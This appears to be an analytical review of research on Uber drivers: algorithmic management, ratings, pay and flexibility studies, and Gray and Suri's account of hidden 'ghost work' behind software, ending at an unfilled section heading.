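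Uber set the fares and could change them at any time. Its contract let drivers charge less than the set fare but not more. When it cut fares, it typically showed drivers graphs in which lower prices brought in so many extra trips that hourly earnings rose, in one case by 25%. Drivers on the forums called this "Uber math" and said they had to work longer, and spend more on their cars, to earn the same amount. Forum posts cannot settle who was right, because that takes records of hours and earnings for many drivers, which economists were beginning to analyse.

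### Surge maps, forecasts and guarantees

Uber showed surge pricing to drivers on a map that turned yellow, orange and then red as demand rose, and showed the multiplier for the normal fare in each area. The passenger's location determined which multiplier applied, not the driver's. A driver who went to an area marked 3.5 could receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5, so a trip that normally cost $10 would bring in $15 instead of $35, before Uber's commission. Some drivers said passengers exploited this by placing their pick-up pin just outside a surge area and then phoning to give their real location.

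A surge could also end because enough drivers arrived to relieve the shortage, returning fares to normal. This is how surge pricing should work for passengers, but drivers who had crossed town for the higher fare paid for the journey themselves. Forum veterans advised newcomers, "Don't chase the surge." Drivers who tried to hold out for surge fares risked a warning. In a September 2014 email, support staff told a driver that a passenger had complained of an unfair cancellation, and that more such complaints could lead to deactivation. Cancelling on a waiting passenger is hard to defend, but support staff also objected to the driver giving preference to surge trips, even though any independent business would favour better-paid work.

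Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said of surge fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rosenblat and Stark think Uber's own messages to drivers undermine this claim. Besides showing drivers a live map, Uber sent them texts and emails about expected demand, and Rosenblat and Stark argue that it described forecasts and measurements in such similar words that drivers confused them. Their examples only partly support this. Uber told Dallas-area drivers by text that demand was "extremely high right now", but in an email about a coming weekend in New Orleans it said it expected high demand, and in a New Year's message it used the word "predict". Even so, the driver who posted the New Orleans email took it as a sign that fares would surge. Another driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when nothing was happening. Support staff replied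 that Uber's predictions were based on earlier years and would never be completely accurate.

Drivers who tried to sign off sometimes received another message saying that demand was very high in their area and ending, "Make more money, don't stop now!" Some suspected that it exaggerated demand, while others kept driving even when very tired. They could not check the claim, because only Uber could see how many people were requesting cars. Rosenblat and Stark call such messages nudges, a term from behavioural economics for prompts that steer a choice without forbidding anything. Their evidence does not show how strongly the nudges worked, which would require counting how many drivers stayed on after seeing one.

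Hourly guarantees put more pressure on drivers because they came with conditions. Uber invited some drivers, without saying how it chose them, to opt in to a guaranteed rate such as $22 or $40 an hour. If a driver's fares came to less, Uber made up the difference. A typical offer required the driver to accept 90% of requests, complete at least one trip an hour, stay online for 50 minutes of every hour and keep a high rating. Under the 90% rule, a driver who received nine requests or fewer had to accept them all to qualify. Although Uber didn't order anyone to work these hours, drivers who needed the money were in practice working a shift with a ten-minute break each hour.

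### Answers from support staff

Drivers dealt with Uber almost entirely by email and text. Many of the support staff worked for outside firms, some of them in the Philippines, and they tended to send standard replies that missed the point of the question. Some drivers believed that software picked these replies by keyword and called the staff "Uber's robots". Others wrote "escalate to manager", hoping to reach someone with more authority. But the staff had no power to negotiate, and drivers had no supervisor to take a complaint to.

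This affected drivers' pay when, for example, passengers left belongings in the car. Uber advertised to passengers that they could get lost items back and gave them a way to phone the driver, but it told drivers that they could not ask the passenger for money for returning an item. When drivers objected, staff typically replied that Uber paid only for trips requested through the app. Some drivers received $10 or $25 for their trouble and others only a thank-you, and they could not know in advance which they would get.

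Uber relied on its own records to settle disputes about fares. Sarah, a driver in Seattle, approved of this because a log of the route stopped drivers from taking passengers the long way round. But Larry, who drove near Austin, lost about half his pay for one trip when Uber cut it after a drunk passenger complained about an inefficient route. Uber restored the money after Larry sent in dash-cam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn.

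### Passengers as managers

Uber had no supervisors in the cars, so it judged drivers by the average of their last 500 passenger ratings. Drivers needed about 4.6 stars out of five to keep their accounts, though the figure varied between cities.

The 4.6 threshold was much stricter than it sounds. A driver's average would fall to 4.6 if 10% of passengers gave one star and the rest gave five. It would also fall to 4.6 if 40% gave four stars and the rest gave five, although most people would not consider four stars a bad rating. Some drivers put up signs in their cars explaining that four stars was a failing grade.

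A single bad rating made almost no difference to an established driver, since one star instead of five lowers an average over 500 trips by less than 0.01. New drivers were much more exposed, because a single one-star rating among their first ten would lower an otherwise perfect average to 4.6. Uber also sent some drivers deactivation notices for low ratings over their last 25 or 50 trips, and three one-star ratings in 25 trips would put the average below 4.6. In interviews by Lee and colleagues, experienced drivers safely above the threshold had stopped worrying about each rating, while those below about 4.7 feared losing their jobs.

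Passengers could not rate Uber separately, so a driver might lose stars over a surge fare, a traffic jam or a wrong turn suggested by the navigation software. Drivers also believed that passengers rated them as harshly as they rated restaurants. The passengers Lee and colleagues interviewed mostly said they were more generous to drivers than in other online reviews, but there were only twelve of them, and few people would admit to rating harshly. Prejudice could also affect ratings without anyone at Uber intending it. If one passenger in twenty gave a driver one star because of the driver's race or accent, an otherwise perfect average would fall to 4.8, halfway to the threshold.

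To protect their ratings, drivers offered bottled water and phone chargers and tried to judge from a few remarks and a glance in the mirror whether a passenger wanted to talk. Rosenblat and Stark call this emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild's term for managing one's own feelings to put customers at ease. Taxi drivers and flight attendants do it too. American taxi drivers could hope for a tip in return, but Uber strongly discouraged tipping, so its drivers did this work mainly for good ratings. After fare cuts, some drivers stopped buying water and snacks, then worried about being rated against drivers who still provided them.

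### Control or suggestions

Rosenblat and Stark conclude that Uber's app had much the same effect as a manager. Uber could steer drivers to particular places and times, make them take trips without knowing the pay, and have passengers enforce a standard of service, all without giving a direct order. It also sent drivers emails that began "Riders give the best ratings to drivers who" and listed ways to behave, such as not promoting other businesses during the trip.

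Uber said in court papers that these were suggestions that might or might not improve a driver's rating, and that some drivers wrongly believed they were mandatory. A group of drivers had sued in California in 2013 to be recognised as employees, and Uber told the court that it made its money by licensing software to drivers for a fee. Judge Edward Chen rejected this argument, writing, "Uber does not sell software; it sells rides."

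Uber's position is easier to defend on any single piece of advice than on the rating system. Passengers may dislike hearing about a driver's other business, and a driver who ignores the advice breaks no rule. But Uber decided that ratings would determine who could keep working, and it set the cut-off. Advice from a company with that power is hard to treat as optional, particularly for a driver rated 4.62. There is a weaker case for calling surge maps and demand messages control, because Uber did not punish drivers who simply ignored them, and more than half of Lee and colleagues' interviewees ignored surge prices.

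The disagreement also affected proposals for new labour law. Seth Harris, a former deputy US labour secretary, and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a legal category between employee and contractor for people who find work through apps. One of their reasons was that these workers choose which customers to serve, sometimes within broad limits. Rosenblat replied in her blog post that this did not describe Uber, where a driver who was too choosy could lose access to the app. Her reply is convincing about drivers' choice of passengers, but it does not address their freedom to decide when to work, which many of them valued.

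### The same app in different cities

Rosenblat next travelled to see whether the job was the same everywhere. *Regional Diversity in Autonomy and Work* (Rosenblat and Hwang, 2016) draws on observations and interviews with around fifty drivers in the United States and Canada. Some barely needed the money. Carol, in Charleston, started driving after her son teased her about never taking her new SUV anywhere. Tanisha, in Dallas, had left a closely supervised call centre and liked being her own boss. Xiao, in Palo Alto, spoke only Mandarin, but completed Rosenblat's trip easily because the app gave him instructions in that language. A minority of drivers did most of the work, but people like Carol had less reason to join a campaign for better pay than those who supported a family by driving. *Standing Out From The Crowd* (Raval and Dourish, 2016), which draws on a survey of American drivers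 and interviews with them, makes the related point that talk of "casual" or "secondary" jobs often pushes ordinary labour concerns aside.

Drivers' attitudes to Uber differed most between Montreal and New York. In Montreal, where Uber was illegal, inspectors could fine drivers and impound their cars, and taxi drivers threw eggs at them. Uber sometimes paid the fines and impound costs, and some drivers said it "had their back". They described surge pricing and flexible hours as perks. In New York, Uber was legal and popular, but repeated fare cuts had made drivers distrustful. Drivers there and in New Jersey who depended on the income felt they had to work during surges or guarantees because ordinary fares had become too low. When Uber sent cheap trips to drivers with expensive cars, drivers in New York and Dallas protested. Miguel, a retired man in Montreal with a pension and a tenant, also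 had an expensive car but didn't mind doing these trips.

Local politics could matter more to drivers than anything in the app. When Austin required fingerprint checks for drivers, Uber and Lyft reportedly spent $8.6 million campaigning to overturn the rule. They lost the vote and left the city. Many former drivers told Rosenblat that they would rather have given their fingerprints and kept working. Uber accepted fingerprinting in New York, a much larger market, and in San Antonio it agreed to a compromise that made the check optional and let passengers see who had passed it. Uber and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed the checks on civil-rights grounds. The databases record arrests as well as convictions, so the checks could shut out Black men whom no court had found guilty.

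Fifty drivers in nine areas is an average of only five or six per area, too few to show that drivers in one city were generally happier than those in another. Still, the comparison makes it harder to attribute drivers' complaints to the software alone. The hidden destinations and surge maps that angered New York drivers seem to have bothered drivers much less where fares had not fallen much and the company supported them.

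### Treating drivers as customers

Uber argued in its legal defence that drivers were customers who paid for its software. In *The Taking Economy*, Rosenblat and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argue that if this were true, consumer protection law should protect drivers from Uber. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, had already accused Uber in January 2017 of exaggerating drivers' earnings in recruitment advertisements, and had called the drivers "entrepreneurial consumers". Calo and Rosenblat welcomed the case but thought it old-fashioned, because the FTC had brought a very similar one in 1979 against Amway, which sold household goods through a network of private sellers. Amway relied on printed materials that seldom changed, while Uber could watch each driver continuously and redesign the app in response.

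Their best example of what the FTC was missing concerns cancellation fees. Uber usually owed a driver $5 or $10 if a passenger failed to appear within five minutes. But the app had no timer, and drivers who were sure they had waited long enough often got nothing. When one asked for proof, support staff answered that Uber's system had recorded 4 minutes and 59 seconds. Drivers also reported ride requests that appeared for a fraction of a second, too briefly to accept, and then counted against them when they claimed an hourly guarantee. In one typical dispute, a driver believed they had accepted every request, but Uber had recorded an acceptance rate of 78%.

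Calo and Rosenblat do not claim to know that Uber did this deliberately. A slow phone or weak signal could make a request arrive late, and some drivers surely miss requests or leave too early. Uber, which commented on a draft, denied any intention to harm drivers by leaving out a timer. They are more concerned that drivers could not find out. Lyft's app had a timer, which showed how easily a company could remove one source of doubt. Calo and Rosenblat want the FTC to use its existing power to demand detailed information from companies, and to protect outside researchers who test apps without permission. They cite the West Virginia University team whose road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions. They also suggest making platforms fiduciaries, legally bound to act loyally towards people whose data they hold, though this might need new legislation.

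This approach could help with missing fees and misleading messages, and would not require a court to decide whether drivers were employees. It would do less about low pay, because a company that announces a fare cut clearly and accurately has not deceived anyone, and consumer law does not give customers a minimum wage or the right to bargain together.

Uber had altered several of the features by the time the essay appeared. Calo and Rosenblat record these changes up to July 2017:

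| Earlier practice | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers' maps gave exact surge figures | From October 2015, Uber showed colours without figures |
| Accepting too few rides could end in permanent deactivation | From August 2016, drivers faced temporary lock-outs instead |
| Uber offered hourly guarantees | Uber said in May 2017 that it had phased them out |
| The cancellation fee was due after five minutes, with no timer | From June 2017 it was due after two minutes, and some cities had a timer |
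| The app had no way to tip | Uber announced a tipping option in June 2017 |

Most of these changes helped drivers, but the removal of surge figures gave them less information. Drivers also still faced pressure to accept rides, now through a bonus scheme called Quest. In March 2017, a driver in Cincinnati could earn an extra $50 by completing 16 trips between noon and 10 pm while accepting at least 85% of requests. A driver who completed exactly 16 trips could decline two requests but not three, and one who stopped at 15 got no bonus. Uber has since introduced upfront pricing, which shows drivers a fixed amount before each trip and has led to new disputes.

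### Uberland

In *Uberland*, Rosenblat (2018) uses the idea that drivers are customers to explain both Uber's behaviour and its arguments in court. Technology companies routinely test different versions of what users see, as Facebook has with its news feed. Rosenblat argues that Uber brought these habits into the workplace. It experimented with drivers' pay without telling them, changed their terms at will and answered their complaints as a customer help desk would. Such experiments can matter more to drivers than to Facebook users, because a driver may lose part of the week's income.

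The book rests on much more fieldwork than the 2016 article, though reviewers describe it differently. Posada (2019), in *Alex Rosenblat, Uberland*, counts 125 formal interviews with drivers. Emily Raine, in the Montreal Review of Books' *Algorithms über alles* (2020), divides the same total into 75 formal and 50 casual interviews, which is more specific and probably right. Rosenblat also observed more than 400 drivers, mostly as their passenger, in about 25 cities over four years. She read forums with nearly 300,000 members in total, a figure that measures the size of the forums rather than the number of people she studied. Peticca-Harris (2020), in *Alex Rosenblat, Uberland*, reports that she rode over 5,000 miles, which works out at roughly 12 miles a trip.

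A twelve-mile ride is long enough for a real conversation, and Rosenblat's rides reached drivers who would never post on a forum. She told drivers such as Freddy, whom she met in Atlanta, that she was a researcher. But she was also a passenger who would rate them, so some may have acted more cheerful than they felt.

Freddy managed a fast-food restaurant in another city and was spending his holiday driving in Atlanta, sometimes for 14 to 16 hours a day. He slept in the front passenger seat and showered at his sister's. He was proud of earning "double money", his holiday pay plus about $200 a day from driving, and said he loved meeting people. Rosenblat contrasts his life with Uber's publicity, which claimed that drivers could earn more than $90,000 a year. She acknowledges that drivers did not individually think of their work as precarious. Freddy's account could also mean that he had made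 a sensible choice from poor options.

Reviewers praised Rosenblat's account of Uber's management but were less impressed by her wider argument. Peticca-Harris found the division of drivers into full-timers, part-timers and hobbyists interesting but similar to what other researchers had found. She also thought the treatment of the wider economy was rather brief. Posada doubted that findings from the United States and Canada apply in Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia, where the law and the alternatives to driving may be quite different.

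The most critical review is *Inside the Gig Economy* (2020) in Issues in Science and Technology, in which Tia Koonse and Saba Waheed say that Rosenblat exposes Uber's sales pitch but accepts too readily that Uber represents the future of work. They note that, by the book's own figures, only 0.5% of American workers worked through apps in 2015. They also wanted a comparison with older industries such as trucking, where companies had used deregulation and the misclassification of employees long before smartphones. That comparison would have helped to separate what was new about Uber from what was just cheap labour. The 0.5% figure is a weaker objection, because ordinary employers can manage people by software too. Lee and colleagues had already noted that algorithms assigned or assessed the work of warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery drivers.

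## Economists' measurements of drivers' pay and flexibility, 2015 to 2021

Rosenblat's research left open what drivers earned on average and how much they valued choosing their hours. Uber had the records to answer both questions and shared them with its own economists and with academics working with them. Four of the five main studies had at least one author on Uber's payroll. The fifth, by Lawrence Mishel, relied on figures from one of the other four. These ties to Uber don't necessarily make the figures wrong, but Uber decided which questions outsiders could use its data to answer.

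### What drivers earned in an hour

Jonathan Hall, Uber's head of policy research, and Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist who would soon help propose a new legal category for app workers, released the first of these studies in January 2015. Uber paid Krueger for the work under a contract that gave him "full discretion over the content of the report", according to Conversable Economist's *Who Are the Uber Drivers* (2015). The fuller version, *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber’s Driver-Partners* (Hall and Krueger, 2016), combines Uber's records with two surveys of drivers that Uber commissioned. About one in ten of the drivers approached answered the surveys.

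In October 2015, drivers in 20 large markets made an average of $19.35 an hour after Uber's fees but before petrol, repairs and other car costs. Among the six biggest markets, the average ranged from $16.23 in Chicago to $23.87 in San Francisco. Even at the San Francisco rate, a driver would have needed to work more than 72 hours a week, all year, to make the $90,000 mentioned in Uber's publicity.

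Hall and Krueger estimated that car costs ranged from $2.94 an hour for a part-time driver in a small car to $6.46 for a full-time driver in a four-wheel-drive vehicle. They left insurance and registration out of the part-time estimate, assuming that these drivers would own a car anyway. Taxi drivers and chauffeurs who were employees, and so probably did not pay for their vehicles, earned $12.56 an hour. Hall and Krueger concluded that Uber drivers earned at least as much as these employees, and often more.

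For full-time drivers, a medium-sized car cost $5.33 an hour, leaving $14.02, only $1.46 more than the taxi wage of $12.56. But an employer pays half of an employee's Social Security and Medicare taxes, about 96 cents an hour at that wage, while a contractor pays both halves. The remaining 50 cents would have to make up for any health insurance, pension or unemployment cover that came with the taxi job.

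Mishel, a labour economist, took benefits into account in the Economic Policy Institute's *Uber and the labor market*, published in 2018. He had once been president of the institute, which Quartz's *The Uber economy is actually just the low-wage economy* describes as a pro-labour think tank. His starting figures came from Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2018), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, who had Uber's records for nearly 1.9 million American drivers from January 2015 to March 2017. Mishel worked down from what passengers paid to something comparable with an employee's wage:

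| Average per hour online | Amount |
|---|---|
| What passengers paid | $24.77 |
| After Uber's booking fees | $22.06 |
| After Uber's 25% commission | $16.55 |
| After car costs, allowing for tax relief | $11.77 |
| After the extra payroll tax on the self-employed | $10.87 |
| After buying the benefits an average employee receives | $9.21 |

Uber kept $8.23 of the $24.77, a third of what passengers paid, although people usually quoted its commission as a quarter. The later steps are more open to argument. Mishel assumed that drivers covered 20 miles an hour at 32 cents a mile, a cost estimate that Hall accepted. Mishel then reduced the resulting $6.40 to $4.78 because drivers can deduct the expense from their taxable income. Wages are normally quoted before tax, however, so subtracting the full $6.40 would be more consistent and would lower $11.77 to $10.15. Other choices lowered the result.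 Uber insured drivers for part of their time online, and leaving insurance out of their costs would raise the final figure from $9.21 to $10.03.

Whether to subtract benefits depends on the driver. In Uber's 2015 survey, 38% of drivers had health insurance through another job or a relative's employer, and for them $10.87 is a better guide than $9.21. Mishel chose to describe a driver who worked full time and lived on the income. Such drivers were a minority, but they provided about half of the rides.

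Mishel also reported that $9.21 was below the minimum wage in 13 of 20 large markets. This comparison is weaker because he had only a national average to compare with each local minimum. San Francisco had one of the highest minimum wages on the list, but Hall and Krueger's figures show that its drivers also made well above the average. Mishel used the minimum wages of January 2018, some of which had risen since the drivers earned the money.

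### Why the hourly figures differ

These figures could easily mislead, as a public argument in 2018 showed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first reported that drivers made a median profit of $3.37 an hour. Hall objected to their method, and Stephen Zoepf, one of the researchers, recalculated the figure as between $8.55 and $10. Uber's own figure after expenses was $13.04, according to a Chicago Tribune report, *Study finds Uber drivers make less than minimum wage* (2018). Mishel's closest equivalent is $11.77, which falls to $9.21 once payroll tax and benefits are deducted. Those deductions account for about two thirds of the apparent disagreement between Uber and Mishel.

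In the same argument, Hall cited an average of $19.04 from his work with Krueger and $21.07 from the newer study, as if the two supported each other. Mishel pointed out that the first figure was calculated after Uber's commission and the second before it. Taking a 25% commission from $21.07 leaves about $15.80, close to the $15.68 that drivers reported in a survey by the Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers. The $15.80 may be lower than the $19.04 partly because the newer data covered the whole country rather than 20 large markets.

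Gross pay, before car costs, is the easiest figure for Uber to calculate, because the company doesn't know what each driver spends. Net pay, after those costs, is what a driver can live on, but it depends on the car and on how much of its cost the researcher attributes to the job. Drivers can reasonably ignore the cost of insurance if they already own a car for family use, but not if they bought one to drive for Uber.

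Estimates also differ in whether they average across drivers or across hours. Averaging across drivers gives someone who drives only on Saturdays as much weight as someone who drives all week. In Mishel's example, one driver works 12.5 hours a week at $20 an hour and another works 35 hours at $30. The average of their rates is $25, but together they earn $1,300 in 47.5 hours, or about $27.37 an hour. In Uber's records, average hourly pay before commission was $21.07 across drivers and $22.06 across hours.

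All these studies of Uber's records count the time drivers spent waiting for requests as well as the time they spent with passengers. A driver who takes $180 in ten hours online, six of them with passengers, makes $18 an hour if waiting is counted and $30 if it isn't. Counting only the six hours would treat waiting as free time, although a waiting driver has to stay near the car and answer requests within seconds. But counting all ten can make pay look too low. Hall and Krueger note that drivers could run errands with the app on, or wait for requests from Uber and a competitor at the same time.

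### What a fare change did to hourly pay

Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, first circulated in 2017, used Uber's records for 36 American cities over 138 weeks to test whether lower fares led to higher hourly pay. Drivers had mocked this claim, known as "Uber math". Hall and Daniel Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and John Horton, an academic at MIT, was married to a former Uber employee. Their research contract ruled out any review of the manuscript before its release.

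Uber changed fares at different times in different cities, so the researchers could track earnings before and after each change while controlling for other influences. When fares rose by 10%, drivers at first earned more per hour. Existing drivers then worked longer and new ones joined, while passengers took fewer trips. After about eight weeks, drivers were spending about 7% less of their time with passengers, and the average surge multiplier was about 2% lower. Together, these declines offset nearly all of the fare increase (1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 is about 1). The researchers directly estimated that hourly earnings ended up 0.7% higher, with a margin of error that included no change.

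The same process works in reverse after a fare cut, so neither side of the "Uber math" argument was quite right. Hourly earnings recovered within about two months, contrary to what many drivers believed, but they did not rise as Uber had promised in its graphs. The recovery also depended on some drivers working less or leaving, and average hourly pay does not include the income they gave up. Drivers who stayed had several weeks of low pay before earnings recovered.

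Drivers also had to do more driving for the same money. By Hall and colleagues' figures, drivers covered about 5.4 more miles in an hour with passengers than in an hour without them, and each mile cost about 30 cents. If a fare cut raised the share of time with passengers from 60% to 64%, the extra mileage would cost only six or seven cents an hour. Drivers were therefore right that fare cuts wore out their cars faster, but this was probably a minor loss compared with the extra work. Hall and colleagues conclude that fare increases in this period left drivers better off and passengers worse off.

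### The value of choosing when to work

Pay was only part of what attracted people to Uber. In the 2014 survey, 87% of drivers said they drove partly to be their own boss and set their own schedule. Uber's records show that they used this freedom, with 65% of drivers changing their hours by at least a quarter from one week to the next.

In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate how much drivers value flexible hours, using hour-by-hour records that Uber supplied for nearly 200,000 drivers from September 2015 to April 2016. Uber could check the paper for misleading use of confidential information but could not dispute its findings. Co-author Emily Oehlsen worked for Uber, and Keith Chen had worked there and still held stock options. Judith Chevalier and Peter Rossi had no material financial ties to the company.

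Their method depends on the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which a person will work in a given hour. This wage changes with what else the person could be doing. If a driver works an hour when the expected pay is $15 but stays at home for another when it is $25, the driver's time was probably worth more in the second hour, perhaps because a child was ill. Economists call the difference between pay and the reservation wage the worker's surplus.

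Suppose a driver needs at least $10 to work an hour at midday and $25 to work an hour in the evening, and the job pays $18 an hour. If the driver can choose their hours, they work only at midday and gain $8. A fixed shift covering both hours pays $36 for time the driver values at $35, so they earn twice as much but gain only $1 compared with not working. If the driver needed $27 for the evening hour, they would refuse the shift, because it would pay $36 for time they value at $37.

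Chen and colleagues estimate that drivers gained more than twice as much surplus from Uber as they would have from less flexible arrangements. They also estimate that drivers would cut their hours by more than two thirds if they had to work inflexible schedules at the same pay.

These estimates apply to people who had already chosen Uber. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, in which the average applicant for a call-centre job would give up little pay for flexible hours, though some would give up a lot. Uber presumably attracted many such people. But the applicants strongly disliked jobs in which the employer could change their schedules, so Uber may have appealed to drivers partly because no manager could change theirs.

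A large surplus also doesn't mean pay is good. A driver with no other way to make money at midday might accept $6 an hour, and would then gain $12 from the same $18 job instead of $8. Surplus measures how much better driving is than the driver's alternatives, so it rises when those alternatives are worse.

Debt is a further complication, because a loan payment is due whether or not the driver works. Suppose the driver in the example bought a car for the job and owes $100 a week on it. Ten midday hours bring a surplus of $80, $20 less than the payment, so the driver would have done better never to start. But once the driver has the loan, driving is still better than staying at home, and the driver's hourly choices may look just like those of someone who owns a car outright. In Hall and Krueger's 2014 sample, 47% of drivers had financed their cars and another 10% leased them, though many would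 have needed a car anyway.

Bonuses can mislead researchers about when drivers prefer to work. A driver who values an evening hour at $25 has reason to work it for $18 if doing so also earns a $50 bonus for the week. Unless researchers assign the bonus to that hour, they will conclude that the driver doesn't mind working evenings. Some of Uber's guarantees and bonuses depended on working at certain times, and Hall and Krueger left such payments out of their hourly figures.

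The comparison with a fixed shift also holds the rest of the job constant. If hidden destinations or the fear of a bad rating make work less pleasant, they do so on both schedules, so the estimated value of flexibility does not measure what drivers would pay to avoid them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that working for Uber "may have other drawbacks". They also say that pay can be quite low because anyone can start driving at any time, which fits what Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found after fare increases. An employer that limited the number of drivers on each shift could keep them busier and might be able to pay more per hour.

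### Men's and women's earnings

The study whose figures Mishel used showed a less obvious drawback of flexible hours. Men made about 7% more per hour than women, although Uber's formula paid both the same for the same trip. Cody Cook, Jonathan Hall and John List, who had posts at Uber, wrote the study with Rebecca Diamond and Paul Oyer of Stanford.

Experience explained about a third of the pay gap between men and women, according to the summary that Cook and colleagues published on Uber's website. Drivers earned more as they learned the job, and men had driven more on average. Half of the gap came from speed, since men drove 2.2% faster and could fit in more paid work. The rest came from location, because men drove more in areas with higher surge fares and shorter waits. Much of this difference in location came from where drivers lived, and a smaller part from safety.

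Hall and Krueger had found almost no relation between drivers' weekly hours and their hourly pay, which ranged only from $18.75 to $19.41 across groups working different hours. They took this as good news for part-time drivers. The later study complicates that conclusion, since someone driving ten hours a week takes four times as long to gain the same experience as someone driving forty. The value of experience also fits Rosenblat and Stark's complaint that Uber told drivers too little, because new drivers had to learn through badly paid hours what experienced drivers already knew.

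Cook and colleagues, writing in the Review of Economic Studies in 2021, found no sign that discrimination by passengers contributed to the gap between men's and women's hourly pay. This is good evidence that such discrimination did not noticeably widen the gap. Prejudiced ratings may still have led Uber to dismiss some drivers, but the pay comparison would not detect this, because a dismissed driver has no hourly earnings to compare. A comparison of men and women also cannot show how passengers treated drivers of different races.

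### Freedom over hours and control over the work

Chen and colleagues measured drivers' freedom to choose when to work, while Rosenblat and Stark described the platform's control over how they worked and what they were paid. The same driver can be glad to stop at three to collect a child from school and still resent having to accept trips without knowing what they pay.

The two bodies of work do conflict over how drivers felt. In Uber's 2015 survey, 81% of respondents were very or somewhat satisfied with the company, which is hard to reconcile with the discontent on the forums. Hall and Krueger checked that respondents resembled other drivers in average hours and earnings, but satisfied drivers may still have been more willing to answer a survey from Uber, and the survey missed drivers who had already quit because they were unhappy. Nearly half of the drivers who started in early 2013 had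 stopped within a year. Even so, the forums probably exaggerated the discontent by more than the survey understated it. Most people drove only a few hours a week alongside other work or income, and those who were unhappy could leave fairly easily.

Rosenblat and Stark argued that pay guarantees and messages about demand pushed drivers into something like shifts. Drivers' weekly hours varied widely, which suggests that they did not usually work this way, though the hours of a driver who followed Uber's latest offers would vary widely too. The pressure was probably real for drivers who depended on the income and slight for most others.

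Uber's surveys are less helpful on whether drivers should be employees. In 2014, 79% of drivers surveyed preferred a description of contract work to one of employment, and about seven in ten preferred choosing their own schedule and being their own boss to a nine-to-five job with some benefits. Neither question offered benefits together with the freedom to choose one's hours. Employment law does not require employers to set fixed schedules. Uber could also have shown drivers the expected pay for each trip, or given them a fair hearing before closing their accounts, without restricting when they worked.

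A minimum hourly wage would be harder to combine with complete freedom over hours. If Uber had to pay it for all time online, more people would log in, each would wait longer, and the company would owe money for hours when nobody needed a ride. Uber would then have a strong reason to limit how many drivers could work at once. Drivers who lived on the income might well accept that, but those who drove only on free afternoons could lose their main reason for doing the job.

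## The argument of Ghost Work and the replies to it, from 2019

In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) describe the people who work behind software such as Uber's app. A passenger can see the driver, but neither of them ever sees these workers. The book grew out of fieldwork with crowdworkers in India and the United States, but it makes the much larger claim that businesses are using software to break ordinary jobs into separate tasks and are hiding the people who do them.

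The argument starts with the API, which lets a programmer call on a person much as they would a computer's processor. A processor gives the same output for the same input, while people bring their own judgment, needs and moods. Gray and Suri give the example of a hungry shopper, who buys different groceries than someone who has just eaten.

The person's answer looks like any other output, so customers assume that software did everything. Gray and Suri set out an early version of the argument in an article. Social Media Collective's notice of that article, *Just how artificial is Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), compares services that hide their workers in this way to the Wizard of Oz, who turns out to be a man pulling levers behind a curtain. Customers who don't know that the workers exist cannot object to how a company treats them, and the law has no settled category for the job. Gray and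 Suri consider task work "neither inherently good nor bad", but argue that when it stays undefined and hidden it "can easily slip into ghost work".

Some of these tasks produce examples for training software, and others handle work that software can't do reliably. Justin, a stay-at-home father, labelled pictures of sofas so that a search engine could learn to recognise a "camelback couch", a term he first had to look up. Joan, in Houston, judged pictures that users of Twitter and the dating site Match.com had flagged as offensive. When "binders full of women", a phrase used by the 2012 presidential candidate Mitt Romney, shot up Twitter's trending topics, the company needed people to work out whether the cause was a hack, a fault or real interest.

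The book's best-known example connects crowdworkers with drivers. In 2016 Uber introduced a check that compares a driver's new selfie with the photograph on file. Gray and Suri ask the reader to imagine Sam, a driver in Chicago who has just shaved off his beard. The software cannot match his two pictures and suspends his account while a passenger, Emily, is waiting for him. Uber's system sends the pictures to CrowdFlower, the company that had paid for Turkopticon's first reviews. Ayesha, at her kitchen table in Hyderabad, accepts the job, which pays nothing if she doesn't finish before a timer runs out. She compares the eyes and dimples and clicks "okay", and Sam can pick up Emily. If a reviewer disagrees with her answer, Ayesha goes unpaid and has no real way to complain.

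Gray and Suri write that they "never saw" this work but could imagine it after spending time with Ayesha and workers like her. They estimate that such exchanges decide one in every hundred Uber pick-ups in the United States, or about 13,000 a day. An essay in the New Statesman lists checking a driver's photograph after a haircut among ghost workers' tasks, and Gray was still using the example in an interview with The World (2021). The example clearly illustrates how one worker's income can depend on a few seconds of a stranger's attention, but it cannot show how often people in Ayesha's position made mistakes or what happened to the drivers when they did.

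### The paradox of automation's last mile

Gray and Suri call the gap between what people can do and what computers can do the "last mile" of automation. Their paradox is that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". Engineers pay people to produce examples, train software on those examples, and then give people the tasks the software still cannot do. Because engineers keep thinking of new uses for AI, the work left to automate keeps changing, and Gray and Suri doubt that anyone can know whether automation will ever be complete.

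Gray and Suri argue that this has happened before. In the late nineteenth century, they write, textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make shirt decorations by hand because the work was too delicate for the mills' machines. More recently, social media companies needed large numbers of people to review posts only after their sites had become popular and their automatic filters had proved inadequate.

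The farm families did work that machines had left over, while the people reviewing posts did work that had barely existed before the technology created a need for it. Only the reviewing work fits the paradox exactly. Neither case shows that the paradox always holds, because a historian looking for leftover work will find the industries where some remained.

The paradox also leaves open how many tasks there will be. If software replaces 1,000 workers and creates ten jobs checking its mistakes, automation has created new tasks, but there is work for 990 fewer people. Gray and Suri themselves call the new labour markets temporary. Gray's prediction to The World that the hidden workforce would keep growing is a much stronger claim, since it requires new tasks to appear faster than software takes over old ones.

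Gray and Suri disagree about where automation will end. Suri told GeekWire that Gray believes computers will never match the human intellect, while he doesn't know and thinks the answer is many decades away. They could write the book together because they agreed that AI would need human labour for the foreseeable future. They contrast Go, a board game with fixed rules and a clear winner, with choosing the best place for a wedding, where people want different things and nobody can list everything that matters. Software has since learned to do many things that have no fixed rules, including some of the book's own examples. The paradox now depends on whether new work has replaced those tasks, which the evidence since 2022 can test better than Lowell's mills can.

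### Who does the work and why

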